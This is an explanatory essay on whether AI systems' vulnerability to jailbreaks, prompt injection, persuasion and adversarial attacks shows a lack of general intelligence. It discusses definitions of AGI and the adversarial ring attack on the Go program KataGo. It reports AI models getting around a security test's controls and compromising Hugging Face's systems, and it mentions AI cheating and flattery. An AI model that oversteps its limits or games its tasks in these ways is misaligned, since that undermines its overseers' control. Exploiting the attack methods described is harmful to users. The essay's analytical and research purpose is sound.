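# Does vulnerability to manipulation show that an AI system lacks general intelligence?

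## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that learns, from vast amounts of text, to predict which word comes next. These models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and also agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell counts among the models' achievements gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. But people also persuade these systems to break their rules, mislead them with planted text and distract them from their tasks, sometimes with tricks that would fool few adults.

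Some observers conclude that a system so easily misled cannot have general intelligence, much less be a superintelligence. General intelligence is the ability to do well at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, though definitions differ on the details. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual tasks. Others reply that being able to do hard tasks is different from being hard to fool, and that clever people get fooled too.

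*The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026), an essay by the media scholar Nolan Higdon in Random Lengths News, describes a con artist who told a woman that he played football for the San Francisco 49ers. When people he had deceived checked the story with a search engine, its AI confirmed it, because he had spread the false claim across the internet. He influenced what the system read without breaking into it. This is an example of manipulation, which means deliberately shaping what a system sees or is told so that it acts against its task, its rules or the interests of its principal, the person or organisation it works for.

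The argument from such cases runs as follows.

1. A generally intelligent system does well at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones.
2. A system that can do this can also tell, in most cases, when someone is leading it off its task.
3. Today's AI systems often cannot tell, even when the trick is simple.
4. Therefore today's AI systems are not generally intelligent.

Premise 1 is a definition. Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and a good deal of evidence supports it. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times report carried by The Spokesman-Review in May 2026, describes how researchers in Italy got 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls just by changing the style of their requests. It also describes a 2025 test in which researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. Their attack success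 rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim, was 100% against chatbots from Meta and DeepSeek and above 80% against models from Google and OpenAI. Strictly, these tests show that the systems went along with the trick, not whether they could have recognised it, so premise 3 also depends on an unstated assumption about what they could recognise.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which links an ability that everyone accepts as part of intelligence to another that may or may not come with it. People who use the argument differ in how strong they claim this link is.

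### Three versions of the argument

The strict version of the argument holds that no general intelligence could be manipulated so easily, so one clear case is enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, challenges a related suspicion, that humans by definition cannot reliably outsmart an artificial general intelligence or a superintelligence. The reasoning behind that suspicion is that if a person can see that a choice is bad, a system at least as intelligent ought to see it too. Casper argues that a very capable agent could still have an "Achilles heel", a stable weakness that produces obviously bad decisions in rare situations and hardly ever shows in ordinary ones. If such an agent is possible, the strict version fails.

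The probabilistic version makes a smaller claim, that easy derailment is evidence against general intelligence. Probability theory makes this exact. Write G for "the system is generally intelligent" and D for "the system is easy to derail". Then

odds of G after seeing D = odds of G before × P(D given G) ÷ P(D given not G).

So D counts against G only if easy derailment is less common among generally intelligent systems than among other systems. Suppose someone gives G a probability of 50%, and thinks that half of all generally intelligent systems would be easy to derail, compared with nine in ten of the others. Learning D then lowers the probability of G to about 36%. If only one in twenty generally intelligent systems would be easy to derail, with the other figure unchanged, the probability drops to about 5%. If none would be, it drops to zero, as in the strict version of the argument.

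These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones. The choice of comparison also matters. A pocket calculator has no general intelligence, yet it can't be talked out of its arithmetic, so not every system that lacks general intelligence is vulnerable to manipulation. A hundred successful tricks that all exploit the same weakness add little more evidence than the first few did.

The diagnostic version holds that a particular failure shows a particular missing concept or skill, but it makes no judgment about the whole system. Someone could accept many such diagnoses and still call the system generally intelligent, or could think a missing skill so basic that the system can't be generally intelligent without it. This version has the longest research history. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, trace it to work on image classifiers, programs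 that label pictures. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that classifiers that could be fooled by tiny changes to an image had not learned the true concepts behind the labels. They compared what the classifiers had learned to a "Potemkin village", convincing on ordinary pictures but fake elsewhere. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that such cases showed deep learning to be superficial, and he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later drew similar lessons from Go programs that beat champions but lose to amateurs.

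### Who argues this way now

Higdon comes closest to the strict version. According to the summary line of his essay, first published on the website Truthdig on 15 September 2026, reports of AI systems "breaking loose" show that the systems are too unintelligent to follow basic instructions. His main example is the break-in of July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got around the controls of a security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

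This is an odd example to support the argument above, because the models broke their limits in pursuit of a test, and Higdon's case against them does not depend on anyone having tricked them. Breaking into a company's systems also takes skill. The cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had done what it was asked to do, by cheating, and had not run amok. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, drew the opposite conclusion from Higdon's. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports his view that such incidents happen because the systems are getting smarter, and that control will get harder as they do. The economist Daron Acemoglu takes a position between the two in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026). He grants that capabilities are developing fast, and blames training that rewards crude measures such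 as user approval and test scores, which he thinks produces a "distorted" intelligence prone to cheating and flattery.

Higdon's essay also makes a better argument, that AI systems cannot interpret the context and meaning that people rely on when they take instructions. This explanation fits the con artist's success better than it fits the break-in. A person checking the 49ers story would look at the team's own roster and wonder who had written all the other pages. But lacking the skill to weigh sources does not support Higdon's conclusion that AI is "not intelligent at all", and his essay grants that AI excels at finding security flaws.

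Mitchell's position is closer to the probabilistic version. She treats the ease with which people fool models as one sign of "jagged" intelligence, which is excellent on some problems and surprisingly poor on similar ones. Her other signs are inconsistency, poor judgement of when to be confident, and trouble with tasks far from the training data. She infers that whatever internal picture of the world these systems have is unlike ours, but not that they have no intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a related complaint in 2025. Firstpost reported him as saying that it should not be so easy for an average person to find a trivial flaw. He was referring to mistakes in school mathematics rather than manipulation, but the intuition is the same. A University of Surrey researcher, writing in Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, makes this intuition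 part of the definition of artificial general intelligence, listing reliable performance outside the training data among the ingredients that current models lack.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière gives the most careful diagnosis in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. Millière argues that the most effective and persistent attacks exploit such conflicts by making a harmful request look like something a helpful assistant ought to grant. A person can stop, ask which norm matters more in the situation, and overrule their first impulse. Millière holds that language models can't reason about norms this way and that training has given them only shallow habits of response to particular kinds of prompt. He argues that models that reason step by step before answering still have this problem. *Cognitive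 Dark Matter* (2026) proposes that models lack something different, metacognition, which is the ability to monitor one's own performance and correct course. Its example is a coding agent that plays a chess endgame badly despite having feedback and tools. The paper concedes that a later model may well handle the same endgame, but its point is about the type of failure, which it connects to a specific human ability.

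These claims about intelligence are often accompanied by a separate claim, that manipulable systems do not deserve our trust. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argued for it at an Open to Debate event on the question "Should we stop trusting AI agents with our information?" She pointed out that an agent organising a birthday party needs access to its owner's contacts, credit card, browser and perhaps calendar. This concern is about access, and it would apply however intelligent the agent was. A company can decide whether to let an agent handle customer records without a theory of intelligence, but it needs to know how often attacks succeed and how much it could lose.

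Trustworthiness and generality can even conflict. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan suspect that an agent can be only two of three things: fast, smart and secure. For a drive-through restaurant, they recommend a system that understands only food orders and passes everything else to a manager. Such a system would be more trustworthy than a general chatbot because it can do less.

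### What each kind of manipulation exploits

Some ways of misleading a language model depend on how it takes in text. The model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, the sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of every message, and the model computes a continuation of the whole. Markers can show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and only training leads the model to give the developer's words more weight than a stranger's. Well-written conventional software separates instructions from data more firmly. If a customer types a command into the name field of a web form, the software stores it as a name and never runs it.

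Prompt injection exploits this missing barrier. Someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. A clerk can tell from the envelope that an order in a letter did not come from the boss, but a model has to infer this from the wording and position of the text. Schneier and Raghavan say that nobody knows whether a language model that takes trusted commands and untrusted material through one channel can ever be immune. They also use "prompt injection" for attacks by the user. It is more useful to call those attacks jailbreaks, because the user carries them out, whereas the user is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

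A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Developers show a model thousands of requests it should refuse, and the model generalises from these to similar ones, as The Spokesman-Review explains. Jailbreaks exploit gaps in this generalisation, since the model may not refuse a forbidden request in an unfamiliar form. The conflicts between norms that Millière describes create more gaps, because the model has also learned to be helpful.

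An adversarial attack is an input or strategy sought out because it makes a particular system fail. It exploits features that the system has learned to respond to but people do not notice. For example, an attacker can change an image too slightly for a person to see and still change a classifier's answer. Goodfellow concluded that the classifier lacked the concept. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the data that people cannot see. On that account, the fooled classifier is tracking something, though not what its makers intended. Every diagnostic argument therefore has to allow for the possibility that a failure that looks like a missing concept comes from a different concept.

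Persuasion works on a model much as it works on a person, through flattery, group pressure or false urgency. Schneier and Raghavan think that current models are far more gullible than people, and they put part of the blame on training that makes models eager to please and quick to answer. When unsure, a model tends to make a decision where a human worker could ask the boss. Newer models have not closed the gap. Persuasion still worked in a later test, after which the researcher Lennart Meincke said in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* that he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely.

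Distraction exploits weakness in telling relevant information from irrelevant information. Mitchell gives an example from research at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this than on the original problems. A distraction can be unintentional, and it is manipulation only when someone plants it on purpose.

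These categories overlap, since persuasion is one way to produce a jailbreak. They also differ in how much they bear on intelligence. A jailbroken model that gives an expert answer to a forbidden question has broken a rule but done the intellectual task well, whereas a model that miscounts the kiwis has failed at the task itself. An argument about general intelligence should therefore rely more on errors like the miscount than on jailbreaks, even though jailbreaks get most of the attention.

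The weaknesses also don't all have the same cause. Schneier and Raghavan attribute overconfidence and eagerness to please to choices in training. They call the lack of an "interruption reflex", the human habit of pausing when something feels off, an engineering deficiency, and think that resistance to prompt injection needs fundamental scientific advances. They also note that a chatbot will answer correctly when asked whether a fast-food worker should hand a customer all the money. The chatbot therefore has the knowledge in some form but fails to use it when doing the job itself.

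### Capability, robustness and the worst case

The main reply to the argument is that premise 2 is false. Capability is what a system can do under ordinary conditions, when nobody is trying to make it fail. Robustness is how well it keeps performing when conditions change or someone tries to make it fail. A system can have much of one and little of the other, so a failure under attack does not change what it can do under ordinary conditions.

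This reply relies on the distinction between average-case and worst-case performance. Average-case performance is how well a system does over typical situations, and worst-case performance is how well it does in the situation it handles worst. Suppose a model handles all but one of a million possible messages correctly. If each message is equally likely, its average error is one in a million, but its worst case is complete failure. An ordinary user will probably never send the bad message, but an attacker will look for it and, after finding it, can send it repeatedly. Schneier and Raghavan observe that training mostly improves the average, while security depends on the outliers.

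Repetition widens the gap. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. So "easy to derail" can mean that an obvious trick works on the first try, which is what makes the con artist's success look damning, or that attempts take little effort and one eventually works, which might be true of a system that nearly always behaves sensibly.

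Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop the philosophical case for the reply most fully. They hold that intelligence has a great many dimensions with no natural way to add them up, so we should expect even an outstanding non-human general intelligence to fail sometimes at things we find obvious. They think the argument usually assumes instead that intelligence is a single scale, with mice low down and people higher up. On such a scale, one mistake that no human would make could place a system far below us.

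Another argument is by analogy with humans. People see optical illusions however intelligent they are, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence. People also fall for confidence tricks. In one case, a telephone caller posing as a police officer talked restaurant managers into strip-searching their staff.

The analogy seriously weakens the strict version, since humans are the standard example of general intelligence and are plainly not immune to manipulation. It weakens the other two versions much less. Millière accepts that people get fooled but argues that they are more resilient than AI systems because they can deliberate. The probabilistic version requires only a difference of degree, and the diagnostic version requires only a specific gap.

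The reply also conflicts with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition of general intelligence as the capacity to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. Many environments, such as marketplaces, negotiations and ordinary inboxes, contain people who lie. General intelligence on that definition therefore includes some resistance to manipulation, so capability and robustness cannot be wholly separate. How much resistance it includes depends on how much weight hostile environments get, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel insist that any way of setting the weights is arbitrary.

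## What definitions of general intelligence say about resisting manipulation

An older definition, very close to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which condenses dozens of earlier definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The paper then turns that sentence into a formula that specifies how much each environment should count. Researchers still use the formula, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) relies on it to define progress in AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence and ASI for artificial superintelligence.

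In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number for how good the agent's situation is, and the agent answers with an action. A chess opponent is an environment, and so is an inbox full of lies. The agent's "universal intelligence" is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action given everything that has happened so far.
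- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each additional bit of description halves it.

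The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula is useful for reasoning about agents but not for calculating a real agent's score.

### What the average hides

In a made-up example, an agent scores 0.95 in environments that carry 98% of the total weight and 0 in hostile environments that carry the other 2%. Its weighted average is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.931, but its worst-case score is 0. A second agent that scores 0.93 in every environment has a slightly lower average and a much higher worst-case score. If hostile environments carried 3% of the weight, the first agent's average would drop to about 0.92, below the second agent's. An agent can therefore have a high average score without resisting manipulation, as long as hostile environments carry little weight.

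Some exploits lower an agent's score more than others. Suppose a one-line trick adds 10 bits to the shortest description of an ordinary inbox, and a long string that an attacker found by a special search adds 500. The inbox with the trick then has 2^(−10), or about a thousandth, of the ordinary inbox's weight. The inbox with the long string has 2^(−500) of it, which is effectively zero. There are also many short tricks, and an agent that falls for one because it ignores who is speaking will probably fall for others, so the losses add up. By this measure, the con artist who fooled a search engine by repeating a lie exposed a worse weakness than a researcher who needs a page of gibberish to break a model.

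One exception is an environment that searches for exploits. Environments react to what the agent does, so a short program could send one message after another and keep whatever works. Its description contains only the search procedure, so it stays short even if the exploit it finds is long, and its weight could be considerable. But the agent in Legg and Hutter's framework remembers every failed attempt and can learn from it, whereas a real attacker can often start a new conversation with a chatbot that remembers none of the earlier attempts.

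Legg and Hutter also describe a trap that an intelligent agent should fall into. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note and each "no" loses it. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes, but on the thirteenth yes the questioner shoots the player. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that yes was the most intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Presumably AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on their measure, would say yes too. Some confidence tricks also begin with a run of honest dealings before the theft, and falling for one shows little about the victim's intelligence. Obeying an order planted in an email can show more, when the text itself shows that a stranger wrote it.

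The choice of weights can be disputed. Legg and Hutter concede that a different reference computer can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Manipulation gives a reason to doubt that appeal too, because attackers don't choose exploits for their brevity, and once someone has found a long string that works, thousands of people can copy it.

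*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an index much closer to a worst-case measure. It groups sets of tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and an agent's score in each family is its lowest score on any set in that family. To reach a given level, an agent's performance must also not drop too far when testers alter the tests. Even so, a single successful attack would greatly lower the score only if one of the sets consisted entirely of attacks.

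### Learning quickly and matching people

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill, since developers can produce skill at almost any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", roughly how much new skill a system gains from limited experience. The lowest grade of generalisation in his scheme is robustness, which means handling new examples of a familiar kind, as when a program trained on photos of cats and dogs sorts photos it hasn't seen. The higher grades are "flexibility", which covers situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen, and "extreme generalization" to entirely new tasks, which Chollet equates with general intelligence. A con that nobody has tried before is an unforeseen situation, so resisting it takes more than robustness in his sense.

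Under Chollet's definition, if a developer trains a model on thousands of known jailbreaks and it then refuses them, the model has gained a skill, but its refusals are little evidence of intelligence. A gullible system that fell for one trick, worked out what had happened and then spotted quite different tricks would do well by this standard. These two systems can't be distinguished by an attack success rate measured on one day. It would be stronger evidence against a system's general intelligence if it kept falling for small variations on a trick after plenty of experience with it.

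*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It uses a theory of human intelligence that underlies most modern IQ tests to divide this standard into ten equally weighted abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, working memory and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

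None of the ten abilities is vigilance, the ability to judge whose information to use and whose to reject. The closest is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, which accounts for 2% of the total score. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside and walks to the cashier, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind. But working out what Mary knows is easier than noticing that she is lying to you, and a system that does the first well could still be bad at the second. The definition covers robustness only as a precaution against cheating, advising evaluators to rephrase questions in case a model has memorised the answers.

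Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) develops this idea by comparing ways of combining the ten scores that penalise a severe weakness more than a plain average does. With a geometric mean, for example, GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage would bring its total down from 57% to zero. This reasoning would help the argument from manipulation a great deal if vigilance were one of the ten abilities. Because it isn't, a system with no vigilance loses marks only where that weakness lowers its score on one of the ten. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google, also starts from a list of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should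 match, and the result from any such list depends on what its makers included.

Google DeepMind's earlier framework is more favorable to the argument. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) define a "Competent AGI" as one that performs at "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults" on most cognitive tasks. The word "most" allows exceptions, so a system might be very bad at spotting liars and still qualify. However, they also say that a model that can write code or do mathematics but "is not reliably correct" does not yet perform well enough. And they count knowing when to ask a human for clarification or help among the "key prerequisites" of generality. Schneier and Raghavan find a similar ability missing in models that make a decision when a worker would ask the boss. A system that never learned to ask would fall short on generality, even if it scored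 well elsewhere.

Under these definitions, AGI depends on what a system can do, not on whether anyone deploys it, so whether a system can be trusted is a separate question from whether it is intelligent.

Of the definitions that Morris and colleagues review, Gary Marcus's emphasizes dependability most. He wants an intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". This fits his view that fooled image classifiers are evidence of shallow learning. But the definition requires only human reliability, and people fall for some tricks. It also leaves open whether reliability means getting ordinary tasks right or withstanding an opponent.

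Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues give it, describes a system that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". The definition mentions neither robustness nor reliability, but its breadth partly makes up for this. Judging whether somebody is trying to deceive you is a cognitive task, and people have an obvious interest in it. A system that does it worse than an average adult therefore meets Bostrom's definition only if this task is one of the few exceptions that "virtually" allows. The same weakness would matter less for general intelligence, which doesn't require a system to beat people at nearly everything.

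### A questioner who wants the system to fail

The best definitional case for the argument comes from a different tradition, which judges machines by looking for their failures. In a 1637 passage that Chollet quotes, René Descartes wrote that machines might do some things as well as we do or better, but would inevitably fail at others and so reveal that they did not act through understanding. Alan Turing's 1950 test lets a judge look for such failures. The judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Since the judge picks the questions, a system can't pass by being good only at questions that suit it.

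The Turing test is harder to pass the harder the judge tries to expose the machine. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It looked for words such as "father" and replied with stock phrases. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. Morris and colleagues complain that in practice the Turing test often shows how easy people are to fool, and the natural remedy is a more demanding judge.

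Some forecasting questions therefore require an "adversarial" Turing test. A well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus, about when the first general AI will arrive, includes a two-hour test in which judges are told to ask difficult questions and expose the machine. This is a tougher standard than any of the scores above, but it doesn't require immunity to manipulation, since one successful demonstration is enough. The judges are also looking for differences from a person, so a machine could fall for a trick that fools most people without being exposed, but not for one that fools hardly anybody. In effect, the test allows a system to be about as gullible as a human.

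Block removed the judge. He was looking for the best version of the idea that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, and he arrived at the capacity to respond sensibly "to a sequence of verbal stimuli, whatever they may be". This capacity doesn't depend on anyone thinking up clever questions, because the system has to be able to respond sensibly to whatever someone might have said, as well as to what they did say. That includes every jailbreak and planted instruction, even those that nobody has written yet. Someone who accepts this requirement for intelligence can argue that a single message that reduces a system to nonsense proves that it isn't intelligent.

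That argument has several problems, some of which come from Block's own discussion. He chose the word "capacity" carefully, because a paralysed person, or someone who thinks it wise to play dumb, can have the capacity to respond sensibly without using it. A trick might likewise stop a system from using an ability it has. What counts as sensible also depends on the conversation. Block notes that if someone says "Let's see you talk nonsense", nonsense is a sensible reply. A model that writes a forbidden recipe in answer to a clever request may be replying sensibly even though it breaks a rule. Finally, no human meets the requirement if it covers every possible input.

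Block himself thought that the capacity to reply sensibly wasn't enough for intelligence. He imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly, a list that would be enormous but finite. A machine that simply looked up its next line would withstand any questioner for an hour. In Block's view it would still have "the intelligence of a toaster", because all its cleverness would be the programmers'. So even perfect resistance to verbal trickery wouldn't establish intelligence.

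Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. *Universal Intelligence* reaches the opposite conclusion about his machine. Legg and Hutter count an agent as intelligent if it performs well in a wide range of environments, whether it works by a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. The dispute matters for the diagnostic version of the argument because, if only performance counts, a missing concept matters only through the other mistakes it causes.

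### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist at the University of California San Diego argued in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current AI has general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). The opening, which Briefly carried under the same title, cites a March 2025 Turing test in which judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. It also cites AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its help with proving theorems. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the conclusion that "by reasonable standards" we have "artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

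Chen and colleagues respond to failures in general terms. They assume that humans have general intelligence and say that it comes in degrees. According to the summary in *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent*, the idea of AGI has gathered extra expectations over time and now often implies perfection. Chen and colleagues also criticise sceptics who, after every success, predict failure at the next step beyond it. Applied to manipulation, this leads back to the analogy with gullible humans. But the comment also calls for fair comparisons, and these would have to include the tricks that work on AI systems but would fool few adults.

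Besides the disputes over evidence, *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment shifts from general intelligence to AGI, and argues that the question itself is a bigger problem than the answer. Another objection is that we should not compare people and language models by their outputs alone, as if both were black boxes. Developers built the models to predict tokens, and what we know about how they work may bear on whether their output shows intelligence. This is Block's position again, and someone who holds it could treat a strange failure under manipulation as a clue to the processing behind a model's successes.

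Much of the disagreement depends on the choice of definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) checks claims about AGI against one definition at a time. It finds that the systems tested in 2025 do not meet the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because that definition requires human-level ability across the whole profile. It also points out that this definition leaves open whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. This omission matters for manipulation because anyone who credits a system with the best work a skilled user can draw out of it has to explain why the worst that a hostile user can draw out shouldn't count as well.

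### Which version of the argument each definition supports

Only Block's capacity definition supports the strict version of the claim, and only if the capacity must cover every input. In that case, people would not meet the definition either. The other definitions support weaker versions of the claim, under different conditions.

| Definition | Does it mention robustness or reliability? | Version it supports |
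|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No, but hostile environments count towards the average | Probabilistic, mainly through simple tricks |
| Chollet | Yes, robustness is the lowest grade of generalisation | Diagnostic, if failures persist after experience |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Only as a check for memorised answers | Diagnostic, if the failure traces back to one of the ten abilities |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, in a remark about being "reliably correct" | Diagnostic, if the system doesn't know when to ask for help |
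| Marcus | Yes, reliability comparable to a human's | Probabilistic, if the system is easier to fool than people are |
| Bostrom | No | Probabilistic, against superintelligence more than general intelligence |
| Block's capacity | Not by name, but it covers any verbal input | Strict |

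## Go programs that beat champions and lose to amateurs

Whether a system can be highly skilled at a task and still fall for a crude trick at it is an empirical question, and the board game Go offers the clearest evidence that it can. Programs have outplayed the best humans for about ten years, yet in 2022 researchers found a method that let far weaker players beat them. A Go program that loses from a winning position has failed at Go itself, whereas a jailbroken chatbot may still do its task well.

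### The game and the program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the one with more liberties usually captures the other first, so counting liberties is a basic skill.

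KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. David Wu, a computer scientist, published it in 2019, and many professionals study with it. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search uses these outputs to follow a promising move, then a promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It runs the network on that position and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Each round is called a "visit", and after a set number of visits KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

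In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate that without search, the version they attacked plays like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 search visits per move, it plays better than any human. With 512 visits, they estimate that its Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, would be over 600 points above the top human player's, enough to win about 97% of games.

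KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network so that the moves it suggests come closer to those its search ranked highest, and its estimates of who will win come closer to the actual results. A better network improves the search, which then produces better games to learn from. This ought to prepare KataGo well against trickery, since the opponent in every training game is trying to win. Proofs even show that idealised forms of self-play end in a strategy that nobody can exploit.

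### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. During training, the adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has that much access. The researchers did not update KataGo at any point, so it could not learn from its losses. In the games, the adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

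The training resembled KataGo's own, except that the adversary played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it to a stronger version, and later to versions with more search.

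A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary first won by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points. It won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search. A modest amount of search defeated the trick, and a hand-written rule blocked it completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it won by capturing a large ring of stones.

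This adversary used only 600 visits per move. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to it with 4,096 visits per move, 82% of 50 games with a million, and 72% of 50 games with 10 million. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary wins 97% of its games against KataGo, which would normally imply a rating about 600 points higher than KataGo's. But a Go novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues wanted this circular result because it suggests that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness, not by playing better Go.

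People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving that program nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone.

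Pelrine is an unusually strong amateur, though. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares his level to an international master's in chess and says readers probably could not do the same. Beating KataGo was easy only for someone who already knew the method, and the method was hard to find. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of KataGo's many users had exploited the weakness in the previous three years.

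### The ring

The attacker starts with a small group of stones inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring. Meanwhile, the attacker builds a loose wall around the outside of the ring, then fills the ring's liberties one at a time. KataGo has many chances to break out, but it plays elsewhere.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before the tenth move, which was reasonable because the adversary had opened badly. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small block of stones that was dead by normal standards. At move 74, it started to surround the ring of KataGo stones enclosing that block, which took more than a hundred moves. Up to move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a straightforward move and won by a huge margin. The team's Go expert thought that a person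 who had played for only a few months might find such a move. After move 189, KataGo could no longer save the ring, and it lost the game.

In games that the adversary wins, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses very late, often just one move before the capture.

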